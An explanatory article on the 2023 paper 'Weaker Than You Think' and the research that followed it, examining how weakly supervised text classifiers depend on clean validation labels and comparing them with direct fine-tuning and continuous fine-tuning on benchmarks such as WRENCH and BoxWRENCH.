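# "Weaker Than You Think": how weak supervision depends on clean validation labels

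## How weak supervision works and where clean labels enter

Weak supervision means training a machine learning model on cheap labels that may be wrong, instead of "clean" labels that people have made carefully. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued that the leading methods owed their reported gains to a set of clean labels, which researchers kept out of training and used to choose among trained models. They found that training directly on those clean labels usually worked better than the methods did.

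Dawei Zhu, Xiaoyu Shen, Marius Mosbach, Andreas Stephan and Dietrich Klakow wrote "Weaker Than You Think" and presented it in July 2023 at the Toronto meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), in a track with the theme "Reality Check". The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award and a Theme Paper Award, according to the ACL Anthology, the association's archive of papers.

### From keyword rules to a trained model

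Weak labels can come from rules, databases, crowd workers or other models. Researchers usually describe each source as a labeling function, a small program that takes one example and either labels it or abstains.

In the IMDb dataset, for example, a model must classify film reviews as positive or negative. The version that Zhu and colleagues used has five labeling functions. One votes "positive" if a review contains *beautiful*, *handsome* or *talented*. Another votes "negative" if it contains *than this*, *than the film* or *than the movie*, presumably because such comparisons tend to be unflattering. A third votes "positive" if a word such as *would* or *highly* appears somewhere before *recommend*. Suppose a review reads, "A talented cast, though the book is better than the movie. I would still recommend it." Two of these rules vote positive and one votes negative, so the review's weak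 label by majority vote is "positive". The third rule would also mark "I would not recommend this to anyone" as positive, because it ignores the *not*.

Together the five rules cover about 88% of the reviews, and their majority vote is 73.86% accurate on the test data. More elaborate ways to combine votes include estimating how accurate each labeling function is and weighting its votes accordingly. In *WRENCH*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared several of these methods and still counted plain majority voting as one of the two best choices for classification.

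The last step is to train a model on the weak labels. Zhu and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters that had already learned general English from a large body of text. They fine-tuned it by adding a classification layer and continuing to train it on thousands of weakly labeled examples. Ideally, the model learns what positive reviews have in common beyond a few keywords, and so outperforms the rules that labeled its training data. But a network of this size can memorize the wrong labels along with the right ones.

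Weak supervision experiments divide the data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The experimenter uses the validation set, which stays out of training, to compare trained models and keep the best one. The test set supplies the final score. The training labels are weak, but the test labels have to be clean, because otherwise the score would only measure agreement with the weak labels. The validation labels could be weak or clean.

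The validation labels are clean in WRENCH, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built. It collects 22 public datasets along with labeling functions from earlier research. Zhang and colleagues meant it for methods that need no labeled data, yet Zhu and colleagues found that its validation sets are typically 5% to 25% the size of its training sets.

Zhu and colleagues used eight of the datasets, all in English. In AGNews, models classify news articles by topic, and in IMDb and Yelp they classify reviews by sentiment. In TREC, they classify questions by the type of answer needed, such as a person, place or number. In SemEval and ChemProt, they identify how two things mentioned in a sentence relate to each other. In CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes 5.0, they find names and identify the kind of thing each refers to.

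| Dataset | Classes | Labeling functions | Training examples (weak labels) | Validation examples (clean labels) | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 9 | 96,000 | 12,000 | 81.23% |
| IMDb | 2 | 5 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 73.86% |
| TREC | 6 | 68 | 4,965 | 500 | 62.58% |
| ChemProt | 10 | 26 | 12,861 | 1,607 | 55.12% |

Labeling functions vary a lot in quality. On ChemProt, a dataset drawn from chemical research papers, the average labeling function is correct on less than half of the examples it labels.

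### Five ways to train on weak labels

The fine-tuning just described is the simplest of the five methods in the 2023 comparison, with no added defense against wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues call it FT_W, where W stands for "weak".

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, introduced L2R, which gives every training example its own weight. Write $f_i(\theta)$ for the loss (the size of the error) of a model with parameters $\theta$ on training example $i$, and $f^v_j(\theta)$ for its loss on clean validation example $j$. With $N$ training examples and $M$ validation examples, L2R looks for the weights

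$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f^v_j(\theta^*(w)), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta).$$

The best weights are those that produce a model with the lowest error on the clean examples. Finding them exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate set of weights, so L2R approximates them one batch at a time. It takes a trial training step, calculates how changing each example's weight would affect the loss on the clean examples, and sets the weights accordingly. An example gets a larger weight if it pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as the clean examples do, and zero weight if it pushes them in the opposite direction. L2R takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

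Reweighting can at best make the model ignore a wrong label. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) introduces MLC, a method that tries to replace the wrong label, so that a picture of a dog labeled "automobile" can still teach the model about dogs. MLC adds a second network that takes an example's features and weak label and outputs a corrected label as a probability for each class. The main model trains on the corrected labels, and the correction network is updated to lower the main model's loss on a small clean set. The mathematics has the same nested form as in L2R, with the correction network's parameters in place of the weights.

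*BOND* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, to find names in text. Its weak labels come from matching words against Wikidata and other lists. The first stage fine-tunes RoBERTa on these labels and stops early. The second stage discards them. A "teacher" copy of the model labels the data, a "student" copy trains on the teacher's more confident predictions, the student becomes the new teacher, and the cycle repeats. On CoNLL-03, matching alone reached an F1 score of 71.40 (F1 combines the share of found names that are correct with the share of true names found). The first stage raised this to 75.61 and the second to 81.48, compared with 90.11 for a model trained on clean labels.

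*Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2020) introduces COSINE, which starts in much the same way and then adds contrastive regularization. During self-training, COSINE takes pairs of examples on which the model is confident and measures the distance $d$ between the model's internal representations of the two. If the model gives both examples the same label, the pair adds $d^2$ to the loss, which draws the representations together. If it gives them different labels, the pair adds $\max(0, \gamma - d)^2$, which pushes the representations apart until $d$ reaches the margin $\gamma$. COSINE also gives less weight to uncertain predictions and penalizes overconfidence, so that an early mistake is less likely to spread.

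### Where the clean labels come in

These methods use clean validation labels at three points, two of which are easy to overlook because they don't involve training on the labels.

One place where clean labels can enter is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the size of each training step or the confidence a prediction needs before it is used in self-training. More elaborate methods have more of these settings. The search ranges that Zhu and colleagues list allow 9 combinations for FT_W, 72 for BOND and 216 for COSINE. Each combination yields a different model, and the experimenter has to choose which to keep. Yu and colleagues present COSINE as a way to fine-tune "without any labeled data", but in their appendix they describe a separate grid search over five settings for every task and do not specify which labels they used to score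 the results.

Early stopping, which means ending training when validation performance stops improving, matters more in weak supervision than in ordinary training. A pretrained model trained on weak labels tends to improve at first, while it learns general patterns, and then get worse as it memorizes the labels' errors. Liang and colleagues found that extending BOND's first stage on CoNLL-03 from 900 steps to 18,000 lowered the F1 score from 75.61 to 72.11. On IMDb, COSINE's first stage began to overfit after 240 steps, and Yu and colleagues write that its stopping time has "drastic effects" on the result. The turning point is easy to see with clean validation labels but not with weak ones, which count a model's answer as correct when it copies a mistake made by the rules. Zhu and colleagues say that both BOND and COSINE relied on clean validation data for early stopping.

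L2R and MLC use clean labels more directly. L2R uses the loss on clean examples to set its example weights, and MLC uses it to train its correction network, so neither method can run without clean labels. Ren and colleagues openly argue that a small clean set is necessary because a model cannot otherwise distinguish right labels from wrong ones, and Zheng and colleagues state the same requirement at the outset. Their claims about the obvious alternative, training directly on the clean set, are more open to challenge. Ren and colleagues say that this would lead to "severe overfitting issues", and Zheng and colleagues say that it "often tends to be sub-optimal". That is plausible for the image classifiers in Ren and colleagues' experiments, which had to learn their task from very little. It is much less obvious for a language model already trained on English text, and the 2023 experiments tested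 this assumption.

Later research has tried to remove the need for clean validation labels. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) describes a label-correction method similar to MLC that uses a validation set as noisy as its training data. The method reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 80% symmetric noise. This result may not carry over to rule-based labels, because symmetric noise is random and favors no wrong class, while a keyword rule makes the same mistake every time its keyword appears.

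### What researchers believed before 2023

The published scores made it reasonable to conclude that, with decent rules and a good algorithm, one could do without most of the labeling work. Yu and colleagues reported 96.0% accuracy for COSINE on Yelp, against 97.2% for the same language model trained on clean labels, and wrote that it matched clean training on AGNews, IMDb and Yelp. In WRENCH, the best weakly supervised method beat training on clean labels on four of the thirteen classification datasets that allowed the comparison, though picking the best of as many as 83 method variants for each dataset somewhat inflates these scores. Where the rules were poor, the gap could be large. On ChemProt, the best weakly supervised score was 61.56%, against 89.76% with clean labels.

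In the COSINE paper, Yu and colleagues found that an ordinary fine-tuned model needed about 750 clean labels to match their method on AGNews. They took this as evidence of how much labeling COSINE saves. But the AGNews validation set contains 12,000 clean labels, sixteen times as many. Anyone with that set available for tuning COSINE could have fine-tuned an ordinary model on a small part of it and done just as well.

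Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers in neighboring fields had run into the same problem earlier. In semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones, computer vision papers often trained on a few hundred labels but kept thousands more for validation. Oliver and colleagues criticized this practice in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), and some later work dropped the validation set and used the same hyperparameters for all datasets. In 2021, Perez, Kiela and Cho made a related point about few-shot learning, where a language model performs a task after seeing only a handful of examples. Some of these methods depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and finding a good prompt takes additional labeled examples, which few-shot learning is supposed to avoid needing. Zhu and colleagues knew of no comparable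 study of weak supervision before their own.

The practice has continued since "Weaker Than You Think", at least in partial-label learning, where each training example comes with several candidate labels, one of which is correct. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) report that hyperparameters for most algorithms in that field are still chosen using clean validation labels, although the problem's definition rules such labels out. If clean labels are available, they ask, "why not use it for training?" They also propose ways to select a model without clean labels. The simplest is to count how often the model's prediction is among the candidates. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the candidates arise, this count ranks models in the same order as their true accuracy. The approach requires the correct label to always be among the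 candidates, which keyword rules cannot guarantee.

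## Clean labels for choosing a model or for training it

A researcher with some clean labels can use them to choose among models or to train one. Zhu and colleagues compared the two uses in four experiments.

### Training on the whole validation set

In its first experiment, "Weaker Than You Think" fine-tuned RoBERTa-base only on each dataset's clean validation set. It fixed the training settings in advance and did not use early stopping, because no clean labels were left for deciding when to stop. The weakly supervised methods used the same clean labels for model selection and also had the weakly labeled training set. Averaged over five runs, direct fine-tuning beat every weakly supervised method in all but one case.

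Direct fine-tuning was run without tuning its settings, so the comparison was not set up in its favor. But the validation sets were large, and someone with only twenty clean labels might still do better with weak supervision.

### Selecting with clean labels, weak labels or none

In the second experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran the weakly supervised methods under three conditions. They selected models with clean validation labels, as earlier researchers had done, then with weak validation labels, and finally with no validation labels. In the last case, they drew five combinations of settings at random from the search ranges.

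A trained model is only worth having if it is more accurate than the rules that labeled its training data. Zhu and colleagues therefore reported the relative gain,

$$G = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P_{\text{method}}$ is the trained model's test score and $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the score of the weak labels themselves. On IMDb, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is 73.86%. If a method reached 85% (an invented score, for illustration), its relative gain would be $(85 - 73.86)/73.86 \approx 0.151$, or about 15%. The measure has a different ceiling on each dataset. A perfect classifier would gain 23% on AGNews but 81% on ChemProt, where the weak labels are much less accurate.

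The methods gave clear gains only when the experimenters used clean labels to select models. With weak validation labels, the methods barely improved on the rules and did no better than with random settings. The methods and the weak training labels were the same throughout, so the difference must come from model selection. Zhu and colleagues concluded that existing methods do not work without clean validation labels.

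### How few clean labels are enough

Model selection required few clean labels in the third experiment. Zhu and colleagues shrank the clean validation sets and measured how test performance changed. For classification, they sampled a fixed number of examples per class. For finding names in text, they counted sentences instead, since one sentence can contain several names or none. The benefit of extra validation labels leveled off near 30 examples per class, or 200 sentences.

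The size of the sampling error may explain why so few clean labels are enough. If a model's true accuracy on IMDb is 85%, its measured accuracy on 60 reviews (30 per class) has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. That is too large to separate two good models, but usually small enough to detect a model that has lost 10 or 15 points by memorizing wrong labels.

The fourth experiment trained models on the same small clean samples. Zhu and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters, and three variants that train fewer parameters. Two of these, adapters and LoRA, train small added components, and the third, BitFit, trains only the model's bias terms. They compared the results with COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods, which used the clean samples for model selection.

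COSINE won when there were fewer than about 5 clean labels per class. Direct fine-tuning usually caught up at 10 to 20 per class. In total, that is very few labels:

| Dataset | Clean labels at 10 per class | Clean labels at 20 per class | Weak training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 40 | 80 | 96,000 |
| IMDb | 20 | 40 | 20,000 |
| TREC | 60 | 120 | 4,965 |
| ChemProt | 100 | 200 | 12,861 |

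AGNews was a partial exception. With 20 labels per class, adapters had moved ahead of COSINE, but LoRA was still about one point behind. In the two datasets for finding names, direct fine-tuning needed 50 clean sentences to beat COSINE on CoNLL-03 and 400 on OntoNotes 5.0, which has many more kinds of names. Those 400 sentences are only about 0.3% of the number that COSINE trained on.

Comparing four kinds of fine-tuning with one weakly supervised method gives fine-tuning some advantage, because the best of several scores tends to be slightly too high. But none of the four was designed for a particular task, so Zhu and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what one can do with so few labels.

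Model selection uses little of the information in clean labels. Choosing one of COSINE's 216 combinations of settings can transfer at most $\log_2 216 \approx 7.8$ bits from the clean labels to the final model, and choosing when to stop adds a few more, whereas in training every clean example can change the model's parameters directly. Selection still works better with two or three clean labels per class, because a model can hardly learn a task from so few examples, while one trained on thousands of weak labels has already learned something about it.

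Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, independently replicated the 2023 findings. On six of the same datasets, they also looked for the number of clean labels at which direct fine-tuning catches up with weak supervision. They made the comparison harder for direct fine-tuning by allowing the weakly supervised models to train on the clean labels after the weak ones. On four of the six datasets, direct fine-tuning still needed fewer than 200 clean labels in total to catch up. The next section covers their own benchmark of harder tasks, where the results differed.

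### Early learning and later drift

Clean validation labels matter so much because they can help people choose a version of the model that has learned the real pattern but has not yet memorized the errors. *Reason to Rote* (2025) shows this order of learning unusually clearly in language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers. One problem in the training data read 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Early in training, the models learned to give the correct answer to such problems, here 5485, although they had never seen it in the data. Their accuracy on the corrected answers reached nearly 100% by step 4,000, and they memorized the wrong answers only later.

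*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) shows theoretically that, in the setting it analyzes, training reaches a point where every correctly labeled example has a loss of at most $\log 2$, the loss from assigning equal probability to two classes, and every wrongly labeled example has a loss of at least $\log 2$. A model stopped at this point has learned the pattern but has not yet fit the wrong labels.

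Language models can stay near this point for some time if the errors are random. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 predecessor of RoBERTa, on CoNLL-03 after scrambling some of the labels. Performance rose quickly, held steady for several epochs (passes through the training data), then fell as BERT memorized the scrambled labels. With 30% of the labels scrambled, validation performance during the steady period was only 0.9% lower than with none scrambled. Tänzer and colleagues concluded that the exact stopping point matters little for pretrained language models.

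That conclusion doesn't carry over to labels made by rules, because a model can learn a rule's repeated mistakes as a pattern instead of memorizing them one by one. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared random errors with rule-made ones. With random errors in 70% of the AGNews training labels, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.40% to 85.49%. On news headlines in Hausa, where keyword lists had mislabeled about half of the training examples, it fell from 83.55% to 46.97%. The loss on each training example was a good guide to whether its label was right when the errors were random, but a much poorer one when they came from rules, because BERT then learned right and wrong labels at similar speeds.

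Weak validation labels come from the same rules as the weak training labels, so they contain the same errors. On IMDb, where the weak labels are about 74% accurate, a model that classified every review correctly would agree with them about 74% of the time. A model that reproduced the rules exactly would agree with them 100% of the time but be right about 74% of the time. Selecting by weak validation score would therefore favor the second model. Real models lie somewhere in between, but their weak validation scores also go up as they learn the rules' errors.

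The early peak depends on the model's pretraining. Zhu and colleagues compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and (by their count) 100 billion words, and found that those pretrained on more text generalized better from weak labels. Extensive pretraining on English can help a model learn the real pattern before it starts fitting the errors. With less pretraining, it has less to use besides the rules' keywords.

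The two smaller models came from *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which puts the pretraining text of RoBERTa-base at about 30 billion words rather than 100 billion. The gap in pretraining text is very large with either figure. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues also considered smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, so network size may explain part of the difference between the models.

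Warstadt and colleagues have direct evidence on why pretraining helps. They trained models on sentences in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one always occurred together. For example, every sentence whose main verb ended in *-ing* also contained the word *the*. They then tested the models on sentences that had only one of the two features. RoBERTa-base usually relied on the grammatical feature, even though the superficial one had predicted the training labels equally well. Models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer did so only if the training data included some examples that separated the features. Training on labels from keyword rules is much the same, since a review containing a word such as *beautiful* is labeled positive even if the reviewer disliked the film. But even RoBERTa-base often relied on superficial features, especially capitalization, which fits with a model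 that does well early in training and gets worse later.

### When weak validation labels are good enough

Several researchers have found that noisy validation labels work well. The clearest case is early stopping. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) added errors to the training and validation labels of standard image datasets and ended training when accuracy on the noisy validation set stopped improving. In 93% of 60 settings, the resulting model was as good as one stopped with clean labels, within the margin of uncertainty.

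Their mathematics explains why this works for random errors. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $c - 1$ classes. If a model's true error rate is $R$, its error rate measured against the noisy labels is

$$R^{\eta} = R\left(1 - \frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta.$$

As long as $\eta$ is below $(c-1)/c$, the measured error rises linearly with the true error, so the model with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. Toner and Storkey also prove that no other kind of label error gives this guarantee for every dataset and every set of models.

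In practice, noisy early stopping also worked for many errors that were not uniform, as long as the correct label remained the most likely one for every example. When Toner and Storkey raised the error rate past that point, the results immediately fell behind those of clean early stopping. Keyword rules routinely break this condition. For example, when a review contains "not recommend", the IMDb rule that ignores the *not* may well make the wrong label the most likely one.

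Using noisy labels to choose settings can also be riskier than using them to choose when to stop training. Toner and Storkey systematically switched 42% of the labels, then used the noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree, a simpler kind of classifier. The chosen tree's accuracy was 18% lower than the best tree's. When they trained a neural network on the same data, its accuracy on noisy labels and its accuracy on clean labels peaked at almost the same point in training.

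In the 2022 experiments with BERT on text, using noisy instead of clean validation labels to decide when to stop training often lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point when the errors were random and moderate. With rule-made labels in Hausa and Yorùbá, the average drop was between 1 and 1.9 points. That is smaller than the 2023 results might suggest, but Zhu and colleagues varied only the stopping point in this comparison. On Hausa, stopping early with weak validation labels did not improve accuracy, which was 46.97%, compared with 46.98% for training to the end.

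Labels from crowd workers are a more serious counterexample, because their errors are real rather than injected. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tested 13 methods on 35 crowd-labeled datasets and found that noisy validation labels alone were enough to choose good hyperparameters. Unlike keyword rules, though, crowd workers labeling the same example tend to make different mistakes, and a method can estimate how reliable each worker is. Averaging their labels can reduce these errors, but it can't remove a mistake that every worker makes.

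Another approach uses no validation labels. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) track how much a model's predictions on its own training set change from one epoch to the next. They found that the changes are usually smallest just before the model starts to fit too many wrong labels, so they stop training at that point. This helps decide when to stop, but not how to choose the other settings. It also relies on a visible turning point in the changes, which may be harder to find when a model learns right and wrong labels at similar speeds.

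### Limits of the 2023 experiments

The finding that weak validation did no better than random settings depends on the range of settings tested. Zhu and colleagues drew from narrow ranges, in which most combinations were probably reasonable. Weak validation labels can still identify a model that has learned nothing, so they might well have beaten random choice in a wider range that included some disastrous settings. Zhu and colleagues also drew only five combinations for each method, which is more than half of the 9 for plain fine-tuning on weak labels but only 2% of COSINE's 216. By comparison, Wang and colleagues drew 20 random configurations for each data split in their benchmark of partial-label learning.

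None of this makes weak validation labels a good way to find the best model, but it does mean that the "no better than random" result applies to these search ranges and may not hold for others. Settings can matter as much as the method. On one news dataset, Herde and colleagues found that a method ranked ninth with default settings and first after tuning with clean labels.

Zhu and colleagues concede that other knowledge could replace clean validation labels, such as a known rate of errors in the weak labels. If an experimenter knew that the IMDb rules were right 74% of the time, a model that agreed with them on 95% of the reviews would be suspect, because a perfect model would agree on only 74%. Clean labels provide a stronger check, since a bad model can also agree with the rules 74% of the time. Finding the error rate also usually requires checking some labels by hand.

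The experiments also cover only English and mostly use labels made by rules. In English, pretraining gives a model a lot of knowledge that is useful for a task, and someone can usually label a few dozen examples. Both advantages are less certain in a language with little written text, or in a field where only a few specialists can judge the right answer.

Language models now also produce weak labels, and their errors need not follow keywords. Recent results are mixed. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on labels from Llama-3.3-70B did worse than those trained on the same number of human labels, and adding the Llama labels to the human ones rarely helped. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on detecting hate speech on TikTok, 3,800 labels from a GPT model were at least as useful for training as 3,800 human labels.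 Three of the four classifiers tested did better with 24,774 GPT labels than with the human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. When weak labels are that good, 10 or 20 clean labels per class are unlikely to replace them.

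## When weak labels still add to clean ones

The comparisons so far treated weak and clean labels as alternatives. Someone who has both can also train on both, which raises the question of how much the weak labels add.

### Weak labels first, clean labels second

Zhu and colleagues tested a two-stage method called continuous fine-tuning (CFT). The first stage trains a model on the weak labels and uses the clean ones for model selection, as before. The second stage trains that model for another 6,000 steps on the clean labels alone. They applied CFT to COSINE, L2R and FT_W (plain fine-tuning on weak labels).

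CFT improved most of the models, even with only 5 clean labels per class. It helped L2R least, and L2R's scores fell on Yelp and OntoNotes 5.0, perhaps because L2R had already used the clean labels to set its example weights. FT_W gained the most, and after CFT it matched or beat the two elaborate methods on every dataset.

FT_W is also much faster. On AGNews, one training run took 0.2 hours for FT_W, 0.6 for COSINE and 2.0 for L2R. Trying every combination of settings in the search ranges would take about 2 hours for FT_W and 130 for COSINE.

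The weak labels mattered less as the clean ones multiplied. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 sentences for finding names, weak labels plus CFT beat direct fine-tuning by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in "Stronger Than You Think", using FT_W for the first step:

| Dataset | Clean labels per class | Clean labels only | Weak labels only | Weak, then clean (CFT) |
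|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 5 | 76.9% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| AGNews | 50 | 87.5% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| IMDb | 5 | 63.0% | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| IMDb | 50 | 86.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| TREC | 5 | 60.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% |
| TREC | 50 | 91.1% | 67.8% | 91.0% |
| ChemProt | 5 | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.3% |
| ChemProt | 50 | 70.7% | 58.3% | 73.7% |

With 5 clean labels per class, the combination did far better on TREC than either kind of label alone. On AGNews and IMDb, the second step made the model slightly worse, although scores at this size varied by several points between runs. With 50 per class, the weak labels added at most 3 points on these four datasets. The gain was larger on SemEval, whose validation set has only about 20 examples per class. CFT scored 91.6% there, against 85.5% for direct fine-tuning. SemEval's rules are unusually accurate. On average, a rule is right about 98% of the time when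 it applies.

The order of training also matters. Zhu and colleagues compared CFT, which finishes training on clean labels alone, with two ways of mixing the labels: adding the clean examples to the weak training set, and filling half of every batch with clean examples. CFT beat both in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin. In the first method, 200 clean labels make little difference among AGNews's 96,000 weak ones. Half-and-half batches give the clean labels more weight, but the model keeps learning the rules' errors from the weak half until the end of training.

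People now use this recipe beyond text. In *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*, Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini (2026) trained detectors to find school buildings in aerial photographs, starting from a list of approximate school locations. A segmentation model, which outlines objects that match a text description, drew boxes around the buildings near each location, producing 8,703 automatically labeled school images. They trained the detectors on these and on 2,985 images of other places, then fine-tuned them on as few as 50 hand-labeled images. They report consistently better detection than from the hand-labeled images alone. The 50 images don't include a separate hand-labeled validation set, so the total number of clean labels is larger, much as it was in the older weak supervision papers.

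### Clean labels that contradict the rules

To see why CFT works, Zhu and colleagues varied the agreement ratio, the share of clean examples whose clean and weak labels match. If the rules label a review positive and it really is positive, the model learns little new from the clean label, but if the review is negative, the clean label corrects a mistake.

Performance fell substantially when more than 70% of the clean examples agreed with their weak labels, and was best when around 50% did. Using only examples that contradicted their weak labels also worked fairly well on most datasets, with TREC as the exception.

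The labels in a random clean sample will match the rules' labels about as often as the rules are right, which is roughly 81% of the time on AGNews and 74% on IMDb, both above 70%, but only 63% on TREC and 55% on ChemProt. This fits the table above, where CFT with 5 labels per class helped on TREC and ChemProt but not on AGNews or IMDb. It doesn't fit Yelp, where the rules are right 73% of the time and CFT still raised the score from 84.3% to 91.5%.

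Using this finding to reduce labeling is hard because nobody knows which examples contradict the rules until someone has labeled them. On AGNews, an annotator would have to label about 100 articles to find 20 contradictions, and direct fine-tuning already does well with 100 clean labels.

### Harder tasks and better rules

The main reply to "Weaker Than You Think" came in January 2025. Zhang and colleagues accepted its results on the old datasets but argued that those datasets were too easy. Most have few classes, fairly equal in size, and need no special knowledge, and some of the rules are careless. They therefore built a new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, with five text classification tasks:

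- Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, using 209 keyword rules.
- Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 product categories.
- Claude9 looks for eight kinds of unfair clause in websites' terms of service, with a ninth class for everything else. A law student wrote the rules. (The data come from a project called Claudette and have nothing to do with the AI model Claude.)
- MASSIVE contains requests to a voice assistant in 52 languages, sorted into 18 broad or 60 narrow types.
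- ChemProt is the old dataset with improved rules.

The crossover point is the number of clean labels at which direct fine-tuning catches up with the better of weak training alone and CFT. On the old datasets, it was mostly below 200. On Banking77 and Amazon31 it was above 1,000, and on Claude9 direct fine-tuning did not catch up even when it used all 200 available clean labels.

ChemProt shows how much the quality of the rules matters. The original rules looked for keywords anywhere in the text, so a rule for *not* also fired on *notable*. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, Zhang and colleagues fixed such errors, dropped inaccurate rules, and made seven rules account for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the sentence. The revised rules were right 63% of the time when they gave an answer, up from 55%, although they covered slightly fewer examples. The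 crossover point, measured by F1, rose from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600. The gain in accuracy was smaller.

Rules also carry over to new languages, which may not be true of hand-made labels. To label Chinese requests in MASSIVE, Zhang and colleagues machine-translated them into English and applied the English rules. The crossover came above 1,000 clean labels in Chinese and Japanese. In Norwegian, where they kept only a fifth of the unlabeled requests and replaced the rest with translated English ones, it came above 1,500. These results fit the caveat that the 2023 findings may not hold outside English.

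Why better weak labels should stay useful for longer is easy to see in a simple model from Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. Suppose that training on $n$ clean labels gives an error of $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \varepsilon$, which falls toward a minimum $\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows. Training on a very large number of weak labels gives an error of $\delta + \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ comes from the labeler's systematic mistakes and does not shrink with more data. The two are equal at

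$$n^* = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1/2, for example, halving $\delta$ quadruples the crossover point.

Xu and colleagues tested this on medical images, with weak labels from models pretrained on biomedical images and captions. The crossover came at about 100 clean labels for tissue slides, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. With more clean labels than that, weak labels from a model called BiomedCLIP lowered the AUC by up to 0.10, 0.14 and 0.08 respectively. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The weak labels limited how well the final model could perform, and using a larger network barely raised that limit.

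The harm probably comes from mixing the two kinds of label in training instead of using them in sequence, as CFT does. With CFT on BoxWRENCH, the benefit of weak labels mostly faded toward zero instead of turning into a loss. For mixing, Xu and colleagues suggest adding weak labels only if a model trained on the clean ones does worse on validation data than the weak labeler does. This test was right in 39 of 42 settings. It requires 10 to 50 clean validation labels, so even deciding whether to use weak labels depends on having some clean ones.

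### How far the two papers disagree

A crossover above 1,000 labels is broadly consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that 10 to 20 clean labels per class are enough. A total of 1,000 labels is about 13 per class on Banking77, which is within that range, and 32 on Amazon31, which is not far above it.

The comparisons also differ in how they use the clean labels. COSINE, the comparison method in the 2023 paper, used them only for model selection, while the CFT models of Zhang and colleagues also trained on them. This probably explains most of the difference on ChemProt. The number of classes cannot explain the crossover, because even with the old rules it comes at 800 labels, or 80 per class.

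Nor does a crossover point show how large the advantage was before the lines met. The scores from BoxWRENCH do:

| Dataset | Clean labels | Average per class | Direct fine-tuning | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 62 | 0.8 | 0.236 | 0.565 |
| Banking77 | 250 | 3 | 0.571 | 0.752 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 13 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 12 | 0.660 | 0.685 |
| Amazon31 | 1,451 | 47 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
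| ChemProt, new rules | 100 | 10 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| ChemProt, new rules | 803 | 80 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| ChemProt, new rules | 1,607 | 161 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Claude9 (macro F1) | 200 | 22 | 0.347 | 0.582 |

Weak labels helped a lot on Banking77 when clean ones were scarce. With 62 clean labels for 77 classes, some classes had no clean example, so direct fine-tuning could not teach the model those classes. On Amazon31, the advantage from adding weak labels was already under 1 point at 1,451 clean labels. On ChemProt, it was 0.4 points at 1,607 clean labels, which is within the variation between runs.

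The paper's text and tables give very different impressions of Claude9. According to the text, CFT stayed 5% ahead of direct fine-tuning. In the tables, with all 200 labels, CFT and direct fine-tuning are nearly tied in accuracy, at 91.4% and 91.3%, but more than 23 points apart in macro F1, at 0.582 and 0.347. Macro F1 is the better guide here because more than 90% of the sentences belong to the ninth class, so a model that never found an unfair clause would still be over 90% accurate. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.11, because that metric weights each class's score equally.

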